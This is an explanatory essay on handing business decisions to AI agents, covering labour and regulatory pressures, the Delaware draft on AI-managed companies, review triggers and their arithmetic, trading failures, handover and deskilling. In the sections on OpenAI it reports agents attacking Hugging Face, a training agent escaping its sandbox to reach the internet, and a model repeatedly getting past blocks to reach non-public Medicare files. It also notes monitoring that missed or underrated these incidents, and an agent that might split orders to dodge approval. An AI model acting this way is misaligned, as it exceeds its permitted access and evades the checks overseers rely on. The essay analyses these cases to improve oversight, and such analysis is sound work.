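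Competition makes it hard for one firm to resist replacing staff with AI agents. Suppose a retailer sells $20 million of goods a year, makes a 3% profit, or $600,000, and spends another $600,000 on eight people who choose stock and set prices. A similar rival that uses cheap agents for this work could lower its prices by 3% and still make the same profit. To match those prices, the first retailer would have to give up its entire profit or dismiss the eight people.

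The pressure depends on how good the agents are. If the rival's agent placed 15 unnecessary $40,000 orders a year and the heaters proved worthless, the saving would be gone. In pricing, Bichler and colleagues found that language model agents earned more than older algorithms that were still learning, but this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used their rivals' prices to work out what every other price would have earned.

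### Do owners, voters and regulators keep their power?

Shareholders can still replace a board that lets agents run the company badly. This protects the owners, but it offers little to workers and customers who own no shares. Owners may also prefer not to interfere while profits are rising.

Voting could help people keep political influence after employers stop needing them. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies spend heavily on pensions because older people vote. But pensioners also have savings and working relatives, and governments pay for pensions largely by taxing people who still work. A country in which most income went to a few automated companies would depend on those companies for tax, and they could threaten to leave. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Some need little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government,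 although Norway has remained a strong democracy.

Regulators can also act, as New York and Connecticut did when they restricted rent-setting software while the RealPage lawsuits were still under way. But companies can contest such rules. Foley & Lardner (2025) reported that several lawsuits were already challenging New York's pricing laws.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If agents stay unreliable at running whole businesses, firms will still need people, and the second step of the argument fails. Progress has been fast so far, but Luna's losses suggest that firms can't yet run entirely without people.

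The argument is strongest about workers' bargaining power, which depends directly on employers needing workers. Its later steps are much more speculative, because they assume voters will keep losing influence without using their remaining power to stop it. Researchers could look for early signs, such as a falling share of tax revenue from wages or strikes that no longer interrupt business.

### What do people say they will accept?

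Americans use AI a great deal, but few want it to make important decisions about people by itself. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, found that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. For each decision, 45% to 54% thought AI should play no part. About a third would let it assist with hiring. The researchers weighted their online sample to match the population, but it wasn't random, so small differences mean little.

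Public concern about AI is growing too. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, quoted by the polling company SSRS, 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned.

People distinguish between tasks. In a 2025 Pew survey, 70% of respondents said AI should help detect financial crime, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). The Rutgers questions were about judging individuals, so they don't show whether people would object to an agent that orders heaters. People may also act differently from how they answer surveys, and someone who dislikes automated shops may still buy from one that charges 3% less.

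In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 25% preferred minimal regulation. Yet in an earlier Pew survey, 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% didn't trust companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). This combination favours simple rules that outsiders can check.

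### Limits for the whole economy

Disclosure is the most popular of the proposed limits. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to reveal when AI makes decisions about customers, and the same share wanted employers to reveal when it evaluates workers or applicants. New York already requires some sellers to state "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". From July 2027, Connecticut will require a more informative notice from some online sellers, stating that they used personal data to increase the price. But a label helps only people who have an alternative, and a customer has no cheaper one if both retailers' agents charge $35.

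Registration would help regulators more than customers. It wouldn't lower prices or change work schedules by itself, but a register of pricing tools could show a competition authority that eight of the ten largest landlords in a city use the same one, before renters have to sue to find out. Registering every agent would be impractical, since a firm may run hundreds and change them weekly. It would make more sense to register the deployer, the vendor and the purpose, and only for uses such as setting rents or managing large numbers of workers.

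Requiring automated firms to have human owners would give courts and tax authorities someone to pursue. It would do little about high prices, because ordinary companies with human investors can use the same pricing software. It also would not prevent gradual disempowerment if a few thousand people owned most of the automated firms. How widely ownership is spread and how governments tax the profits probably matter more than whether each firm has a human owner.

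Sector exclusions are the most direct answer to competitive pressure. If every bank had to have a person decide on refused loans, no bank would lose business to a domestic rival for paying loan officers. The rent laws in New York and Connecticut already work a little like this, because they bar every landlord in the state from using certain software. But exclusions also prevent good uses. A ban on agents in lending could leave the baker waiting three weeks for an answer about her van, and foreign lenders might offer her a faster one online. Legislators can reduce this harm by excluding particular decisions, such as refusing a loan but not approving one, instead of whole industries.

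## What should trigger a return to human control?

A business that lets an agent act by itself has to decide when a person will step back in. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that stops the agent or passes its decision to a person. The heater retailer's $25,000 limit on orders is one example. Setting triggers in advance helps because once trouble starts, the people watching may be busy or hope it will pass.

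### Four kinds of trigger

| Kind | Examples at the retailer | Who detects it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of one decision | A large order, a contract it can't cancel, a dismissal, a purchase outside the agent's job | Payment or contract software, before the action takes effect | The software holds that decision for a person, and the agent continues with the rest |
| Signs of decline | More wrong orders, mounting losses, more complaints | Staff who recheck a sample, the finance team, customer service | A manager lowers the agent's limits or approves every order until she finds the cause |
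| Events | A security breach, an injured customer, a missing log | Security staff, customers, software that checks the logs | Staff stop the agent, save its records and tell the people affected |
| Market-wide stress | Every supplier's price doubles in a morning | An exchange, marketplace or regulator | Everyone pauses, or the retailer freezes its own prices and orders |

Triggers should not rely mainly on the agent to detect problems. Luna failed to record most of a worker's late arrivals at Andon Market, so a trigger based on its records would have fired late or not at all. A missing log should also count as an event, because without it nobody can tell whether something went wrong that day.

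Individual decisions should be checked before any step that can't be undone. Artzt and deVadoss warn that when several agents work in a chain, a later agent may treat an earlier one's mistake as fact and act on it irreversibly before anyone has reviewed the whole chain. If a retailer uses one agent to count stock and another to sign contracts, it needs the check before the second agent signs.

Checks on single decisions also miss small errors that add up. Ten unnecessary orders of $4,000 cost as much as one of $40,000, but none of them reaches the $25,000 limit. An agent trying to finish its task quickly might split a large order to avoid waiting for approval. The retailer should also cap the agent's weekly spending with each supplier and watch for signs that its performance is declining.

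### When is a decision worth a person's time?

For ordinary commercial decisions, a firm can calculate where to set the limit. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, q the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review.

1. Without a review, the firm expects to lose p × L.
2. With a review, it expects to lose p × (1 − q) × L, because some errors still get through.
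3. The review therefore saves p × q × L on average.
4. So the firm should send the decision to a person when

p × q × L > c

(In the earlier formula for reviewers' mistakes, c stood for the share of errors corrected, which is q here.)

Suppose the purchasing manager needs ten minutes to check an order and her time costs $72 an hour, so c, the cost of a review, is $12. If the agent gets 1% of orders wrong and she catches 60% of those, a review pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds 12 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or $2,000. If she catches only 20%, the threshold rises to $6,000.

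L is the loss, which may be much less than the price. If the retailer loses a fifth of what it paid when it returns unwanted heaters, a $10,000 order puts $2,000 at risk. On these figures the $25,000 limit is too high. An order just below it puts almost $5,000 at risk, so a $12 review would save about $30 on average. The limit would be about right if the agent got only four orders in 1,000 wrong.

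The chance of error also varies from order to order. If the agent's stock figure differs from the warehouse's, p might be 20%, which makes a review worthwhile for any loss above $100. A trigger based on the mismatch will find far more errors than one based only on size.

Reviewers also cancel some good orders. If the manager wrongly cancels 2% of good orders at a cost of $100 each, every review costs about $2 more and the threshold rises to about $2,330. If more orders exceed the threshold than she has time to check properly, the retailer must raise the threshold or find another reviewer.

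The formula gives a higher threshold when reviewers are worse, so a careless firm could misuse it by citing its poor reviewers as a reason to review less. The arithmetic is correct, since a bad review is worth less, but the errors remain. The firm should improve its reviews or limit how much the agent can lose.

American judges use similar reasoning to decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) weighs the burden of precautions against the harm an AI agent could do at scale, and concludes that no responsible director could approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority.

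### Rights and catastrophes need fixed rules

The formula gives bad answers when most of the loss falls on someone other than the business. Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs the retailer $1,500 in recruitment and training and the shop assistant $30,000 in wages. If L includes only the retailer's loss, the agent may dismiss her without review. Including her loss would fix this example, but the retailer has little reason to include it. Her claim to be heard also doesn't depend on how often the agent is wrong. Every dismissal should therefore go to a person, whatever p and L are.

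The formula is hard to apply to catastrophic losses because nobody knows p. Suppose the retailer thinks each order has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $10 million fire. A review would save $6 on average, so under the formula it isn't worth doing. But if the true chance is one in 100,000, the review would save $60. At 100,000 orders a year, the first estimate means a fire every ten years on average and the second means one every year. The retailer could only find out which is right by waiting to see how often fires happen.

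Limited liability makes this worse, because a company with only $1 million has little reason to count the other $9 million of a $10 million loss. A fixed rule, such as never buying a heater without a current safety certificate, works better. Software can enforce it on every order for very little money.

### Lessons from automated trading

Stock markets have used fast automated systems for longer than most industries, and their worst failures show what happens when a warning doesn't trigger a shutdown. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest stock traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the causes in a 2013 order.

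A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, because it didn't register that earlier ones had gone through. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

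Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so if a manager had taken five minutes to answer the phone, the firm would already have lost about $50 million. An enforced limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. SEC rules already required brokers to have automated controls that block orders above preset limits, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

Since 2018, EU rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. It can't undo completed trades. Knight still owned billions of dollars of shares it didn't want after its algorithm was stopped, and a retailer that switches off its purchasing agent still has to honour the contracts the agent has signed.

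Circuit breakers stop a whole market instead of one firm, so no trader loses business to a rival by stopping. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and close until the next day if it reaches 20%. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

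Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices fell too briefly to trip the market-wide circuit breakers of the time, but a five-second halt in one important futures market preceded the recovery. A badly designed circuit breaker can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full-day halt at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system. Critics thought traders had rushed to sell as the first threshold approached, to avoid being locked in.

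Most goods aren't sold on an exchange that can halt all trading. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to over $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each program followed a simple rule that might have worked well against a human competitor. A retailer can protect itself by requiring a person to approve any price above, say, twice last month's average, even if it doesn't know what is happening in the rest of the market.

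### Delaware's grounds for stopping an AIC

The June draft from the Delaware General Assembly includes triggers for companies managed by an AI agent. Under § 8009, the sandbox's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a person the Secretary chooses, could immediately suspend or remove a participant and order its AIC to close. The administrator would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has done, is doing or is about to do any of the following:

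- break the rules of the sandbox or of AICs
- engage in unfair or deceptive trade practices
- break state or federal criminal law
- act against public policy or harm the interests of the state or its residents
- go outside the AIC's authorised purpose
- go outside the application that officials approved

The administrator could therefore act before anyone was hurt. But the list mostly concerns unlawful or unauthorised conduct, and an agent can lose money and make mistakes while acting lawfully and within its authority. To stop an agent that is merely performing worse over time, officials would have to rely on the broad ground about harm. The wording also refers to what the participant, meaning the AIC's owner, does. An owner might argue that the agent acted on its own, though officials would probably reject that argument.

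An owner could appeal the administrator's decision to the sandbox committee. The Secretary of State chairs that committee and appoints two of its ten voting members, so the appeal is not very independent. If the committee itself suspends the owner, the draft allows no appeal.

Under Section 81-601, an AIC would dissolve, or close permanently, if its operating agreement required it, its owner decided to close it, or it had no owner. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it for cause. The listed causes are having too little capital, acting outside the stated purpose, engaging in unlawful activities, and having no AI agent for at least 30 days in a row. The court could choose a milder remedy instead.

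The hotel guest with an unpaid $2 million judgment could seek the company's closure on the capital ground, although closing a company with $300,000 wouldn't get her much more money. The 30-day ground could lead an owner to restart a dangerous agent too soon, because a creditor could seek the company's closure if the owner switched the agent off for a six-week investigation. Legislators could fix this by not counting time when the agent is off for safety reasons.

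Officials would also depend heavily on owners for information. Under § 8010, an owner must report a failed test and promptly report a security breach, but the draft sets no deadline in hours or days. An owner that reports a problem may lose its place in the sandbox, which gives owners a reason to delay reporting.

### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI first paused training in 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on models meant for release.

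The trigger for Astra needed very little proof. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded only that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the extra precautions by 25 days. (OpenAI made both judgements itself.)

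A business can use the same approach when a supplier replaces the model inside its agent, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old error rate may no longer apply. The retailer could send more orders to a person until the new model has passed its tests.

OpenAI responded late to the attack on Hugging Face, which it discovered on 20 July and then moved to stop. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem.

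*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. This led OpenAI to pause training a second time, for its most advanced models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

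So detection worked fairly well in this case, and the delay was between noticing the problem and stopping the agent. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in other cases the monitoring gave some alerts too low a severity. When an agent had not found the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes also assumed that it had not got outside. A trigger should respond to a forbidden attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the retailer's agent tries to log in to a supplier's accounts and fails, someone should still find out why.

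### Eighty-four days in Australia

An earlier incident went unnoticed for weeks. In June, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about Australia's public spending on medicines. The model got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

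Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August. The later times in the table come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI found it | 54 days |
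| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency | 30 days |
| From the email until the agency's security staff saw it | About 36 hours |
| From the email until the agency took the portal offline | More than five days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | Nine days |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the incident, which it found only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review its earlier training and testing. The repeated blocks could have triggered a return to human control in June. An agent working on a research question has no good reason to keep trying to get around blocks, and software can count blocked requests without understanding the agent's goal.

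OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But its account was still incomplete after a month of checking. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, while OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The agency could have taken the portal offline if it had received even an incomplete warning in August.

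Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and he supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Such reporting could follow the GDPR, under which a company that discovers a breach of personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours and can send the details in stages. That rule wouldn't cover a breach like this one if no personal data was involved, so a law on AI agents would need to apply to any unauthorised entry.

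The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off mailbox that attracts hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The agency first rated the incident low-impact. A trigger for giving notice works better if both sides already know whom to call.

### False alarms and late action

A more sensitive trigger catches harm sooner but also stops more good work. A firm can estimate this trade-off when the trigger is a sign of declining performance. Suppose the retailer rechecks 100 randomly chosen orders every week and finds every error among them. The agent normally gets 1% of orders wrong, and the retailer wants to notice quickly if that rises to 5%.

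| Errors in the sample that trigger action | False alarms a year at a 1% error rate | Chance of noticing a rise to 5% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 14 | 96% |
| 3 | About 4 | 88% |
| 4 | About 1 | 74% |
| 6 | Almost none | 38% |

A trigger of three or four errors looks sensible here. A trigger of four has about a 93% chance of detecting the change within two weeks and causes roughly one false alarm a year. If each wrong order could injure someone, a trigger of two would be better.

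For sudden events, whether to pause depends on how the cost of pausing compares with the cost of the problem it might prevent. Suppose an hour's pause costs the retailer $500 and a real problem would cost it $40,000. Pausing then pays for itself if at least one alarm in 80 is real. Most firms should therefore tolerate many false alarms, if pauses are short and easy to reverse.

Triggers can't be too sensitive, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Toyota's assembly lines handle this well. Any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point, so most pulls cause little disruption. Similarly, software could hold a purchasing agent's suspicious order at once and give a manager two hours to release it.

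The firm must also decide what happens if nobody answers. A purchase order should lapse, because otherwise a manager's absence would count as approval. But stopping can also cause harm. If an agent runs the payroll, a sudden stop on payday could leave staff unable to pay their rent, so it might be better to repeat last month's payments and hold only the unusual ones.

### Who should hold the trigger?

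The person who profits from an agent should not be the only one who can stop it. The retailer's operations chief, for example, gets a bonus equal to a tenth of the $400,000 a year that the company saves by skipping safety checks on suppliers. A month's pause would cost the company about $33,000 in savings but avoid about $42,000 in expected losses from fires. Including the $3,300 it would save on her bonus, the company would be about $12,000 better off. She would lose that $3,300 and gain only about $120 through her 1% of the shares.

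The retailer could let the head of product safety stop the agent without asking her, and make sure that his pay doesn't depend on the savings. A small shop may have nobody like that, but the owner can ask the bank to block payments above a set amount, which neither the agent nor the owner can then persuade the bank to lift on impulse.

Large AI developers have more elaborate arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal safety group may examine the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. These checks should help when a product team is in a hurry, but everyone involved still belongs to the organisation that a delay would harm. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI two days before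 the document was published, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

Competition can weaken a promise to stop, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to others that carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them, but rolled back this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI's pauses show that a company may stop anyway, at least for a few weeks and after serious incidents.

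Where competition is strong or most of the harm would fall on outsiders, somebody outside the firm should also be able to stop the agent, as stock exchanges can. Unlike the firm, a regulator is biased towards stopping an agent, because they lose nothing by stopping a safe one but may lose their job if they fail to stop a dangerous one. It would be fairer to let officials stop an agent immediately and then give the firm a quick hearing before an independent judge, which Delaware's draft does not offer.

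## How can people take decisions back, and when may automation resume?

A business may be able to stop an agent within a minute but no longer employ enough people to do its work by hand. Suppose the heater retailer's agent places 400 orders a day, and a trained buyer needs 20 minutes to place one. Replacing the agent completely would take 17 buyers working eight-hour days. If the retailer has only three, they can place 72 orders a day, 18% of the usual number, and somebody has to decide which orders to place.

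### A handover in order

Say a weekly check finds too many wrong orders, and the retailer stops its purchasing agent on a Monday morning in November. Its staff then have seven jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Revoke access. Technical staff cancel the agent's passwords, payment card and connections to other software. They keep its notes and logs, which investigators will need.
2. Freeze pending actions. They hold every order, payment and email that the agent has prepared but not sent.
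3. Find commitments already made. The finance team lists the contracts the agent has signed and anything it has promised by email.
4. Decide what to reverse. The purchasing manager goes through that list and cancels orders where cancelling costs less than going ahead.
5. Keep essential services running. The three buyers restock the goods the shops can't do without, and other orders wait.
6. Tell the people affected. Suppliers need to know whom to contact, and customers need to know which deliveries will be late.
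7. Give named people authority. The purchasing manager can sign orders, the finance chief can release payments, and each has a deputy.

Revoking access is harder when agents share it. Specialists interviewed by Elsayed and Jones said that an agent usually runs with the permissions of the employee who created it and can pass that access on to other agents. If the operations chief set up the purchasing agent through her own account, a second agent that received its access may still be able to order heaters after the first one stops. Nearly all the specialists wanted an inventory of agents and their owners, and they also saw a use for maps of the connections between agents. The retailer has to prepare both in advance.

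An agent that placed bad orders may also have kept bad records. The finance team should compare the agent's list of contracts with bank statements, and ask the largest suppliers what they think the retailer has ordered.

The manager should not reverse every order she can. If returning 2,000 unwanted heaters would cost $8,000 and storing them until next winter would cost $3,000, she should keep them. She also has to consider shipping times, and should review a $4,000 order that ships at noon before a $40,000 one that ships on Friday.

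*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and aircraft, recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in the air, someone or something has to keep the process stable. This advice is also useful for essential services. The retailer can stop buying garden furniture for a fortnight in November, but it has to keep paying its staff and answering customers whose heaters are smoking.

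The last two jobs need an early start. A supplier that has dealt with the agent for a year may be entitled to rely on the agent's orders until told otherwise, so the retailer should tell suppliers on Monday morning that it has stopped the agent. A bank normally acts only on instructions from people it has on file. If the finance chief is on holiday and her deputy isn't on file, the retailer can't pay anyone once the agent is stopped.

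### Why the ability to take over fades

Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Once a machine does the routine work, people are left to watch it and take over when it fails. But their skills deteriorate without use, and they recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. They also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

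She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. The retailer's purchasing manager is in the same position if she bought heaters for ten years before the retailer began using the agent. Her replacement may only ever have watched the agent buy them.

Even an expert needs time to catch up. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A buyer who takes over on Monday morning doesn't know which supplier is running late or which has just raised its prices. A one-page daily summary from the retailer's own records would cheaply provide much of this information.

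### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence of this kind of decline in skilled workers who use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out suspicious growths. The centres then used the AI for some procedures and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

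The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started highest, which would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is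 also lower than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to do their job in three months. The researchers suspect that the doctors relied on the AI too much and became less focused without it. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and treats it as an early signal.

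A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
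|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some decline.

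Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the first days of a handover would be the most dangerous, and people would improve as they got used to working without it.

### How far does this carry over to business?

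The medical figures don't show how many more mistakes a buyer would make. A doctor has to watch a moving image constantly to spot a growth, whereas a buyer can stop, telephone the warehouse or ask a colleague. Taking over from the automation is therefore probably easier in purchasing than in colonoscopy.

In other ways it may be harder. The Polish doctors kept practising because they still did nearly half of their procedures without AI, but a purchasing manager whose agent places every order gets no practice. Even if she remembers how to buy heaters, her knowledge goes out of date as suppliers close, prices change and contracts expire, unlike a doctor's knowledge of the bowel.

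Bainbridge's argument therefore seems sound for business, but the size of the effect is unknown. The retailer could measure it by giving its buyers 20 old purchasing problems every few months, without the agent's answers, and comparing their results with those from before it introduced the agent.

### Commonwealth Bank cancels 45 job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. It reversed the decision in August. The bank had claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the bank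 to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The two accounts could both be true, since a bot could take 2,000 calls a week while the total rose by more than that. The bank acknowledged to HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment, but this doesn't mean that it gave up the bot.

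The reversal was easy because it came within weeks, when the staff could carry on working. A year later, many of them would have found other work and the bank would have had to train replacements. A firm can keep reversal easy by waiting to dismiss people until the agent has been through a busy season.

The bank has continued to cut jobs. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports union figures of around 300 roles cut in February 2026 and 120 in April, of which six were "impacted by automation". In July the union counted another 176 technology jobs and about 100 elsewhere, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech jobs*. The cuts total about 700 jobs at a bank with around 49,000 staff. The union says the bank privately gave workflow automation as one reason for the July cuts, but the bank has denied that its technology cuts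 result directly from AI. In February it announced a A$90 million programme to retrain staff and help them find other roles.

One bank's experience shows that the people doing the work may notice a problem before management does, and that they may need a union or a tribunal to get anyone to check. A single case can't establish how often firms regret replacing people.

### Could an empty company take over from its agent?

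The Delaware General Assembly's June draft bill on AI-managed companies would require a company without a manager to get a new AI agent within 30 days, and the owner to run the business until then (§ 81-301). Applicants would also need a plan for winding the business down, including emergency measures to stop the agent and a way to meet or transfer its obligations. They would have to swear that they can shut the agent off.

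Some obligations would outlast the test. Suppose an AIC sells heaters to a hotel company and promises to service them for three years. A test lasts at most two years, so the owner would then have to service the heaters or find someone else to do it.

These duties are sensible for an owner with staff, but the owner in the sandbox would be a company, and the draft doesn't require it to employ anyone. A shell company with no staff and one lawyer as its representative could promise on paper to hire a contractor if the agent failed. Because the draft doesn't define what managing involves, the company might even ask a second AI agent what to do and have the lawyer sign its answer.

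If the shell did nothing, it would probably breach its duty of care to the AIC. But only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so the shell would have to sue itself. Officials could close the AIC instead, but the same shell would then be responsible for winding it up. If the shell went bankrupt, it would automatically stop being the owner, and its legal representative may wind up the AIC but doesn't have to. A court could appoint a receiver, who would have to be paid from whatever money was left.

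So a shell could comply on paper but probably not in practice. The sandbox committee could prevent this without changing the bill, since it may set extra conditions for applicants. It could require the names of people who have run a similar business, along with a standby contract the owner has already paid for.

Another problem with the 30-day limit is that the owner can appoint a new agent without finding out what went wrong. The owner might argue that a slightly altered copy of the old agent counts as new. It is also unclear whether an AIC "lacks a manager" when its agent is switched off but still holds the title. If it doesn't, the owner's duty to take over might never begin.

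### When may the agent start again?

Somebody should know what caused the problem before the agent is restarted. A period without further trouble is not enough, since an agent that is switched off makes no mistakes. If the purchasing agent was reading an old stock file, the retailer can give it the right one. Sometimes nobody can work out why a model did what it did, and the agent should then return only to jobs where a repeat would do little harm, such as small orders that the supplier will take back.

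The fix needs to be tested on enough orders. If the fault spoiled one order in 100, an unfixed agent would still get through 100 test orders without spoiling any 37% of the time. With 300 orders, that falls to 5%. The agent can draft these orders while people place the real ones, but checking 300 drafts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, or just over six working days for one buyer.

All this depends on trustworthy records. Software that the agent can't alter should keep the log, and staff should check part of it against bank statements. If a week of records is missing, the retailer may not know whom the agent harmed, let alone whether the fault is gone.

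The retailer should also compensate the victims before the agent starts earning money again, which gives it a reason to settle quickly. But the restart can't wait for every lawsuit to end, because one weak claim could then keep a safe agent off for years. It would be fairer for the retailer to pay the undisputed claims and set money aside for the rest. Similarly, the Delaware draft lets a court decide how much security to provide for future claims when an AIC is closing.

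Finally, someone who doesn't profit from the restart should approve it, so the head of product safety is again a better choice than the operations chief. The safety head may be too cautious, because he loses nothing from a longer pause. The retailer could give him a deadline and ask for written reasons if he refuses. A small shop could ask its accountant or insurer to approve the restart.

If the pause itself endangers people, part of the work may have to resume sooner. A bank that has stopped its fraud-detection agent could let it flag payments again while staff decide which ones to block.

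### What do standby staff and drills cost?

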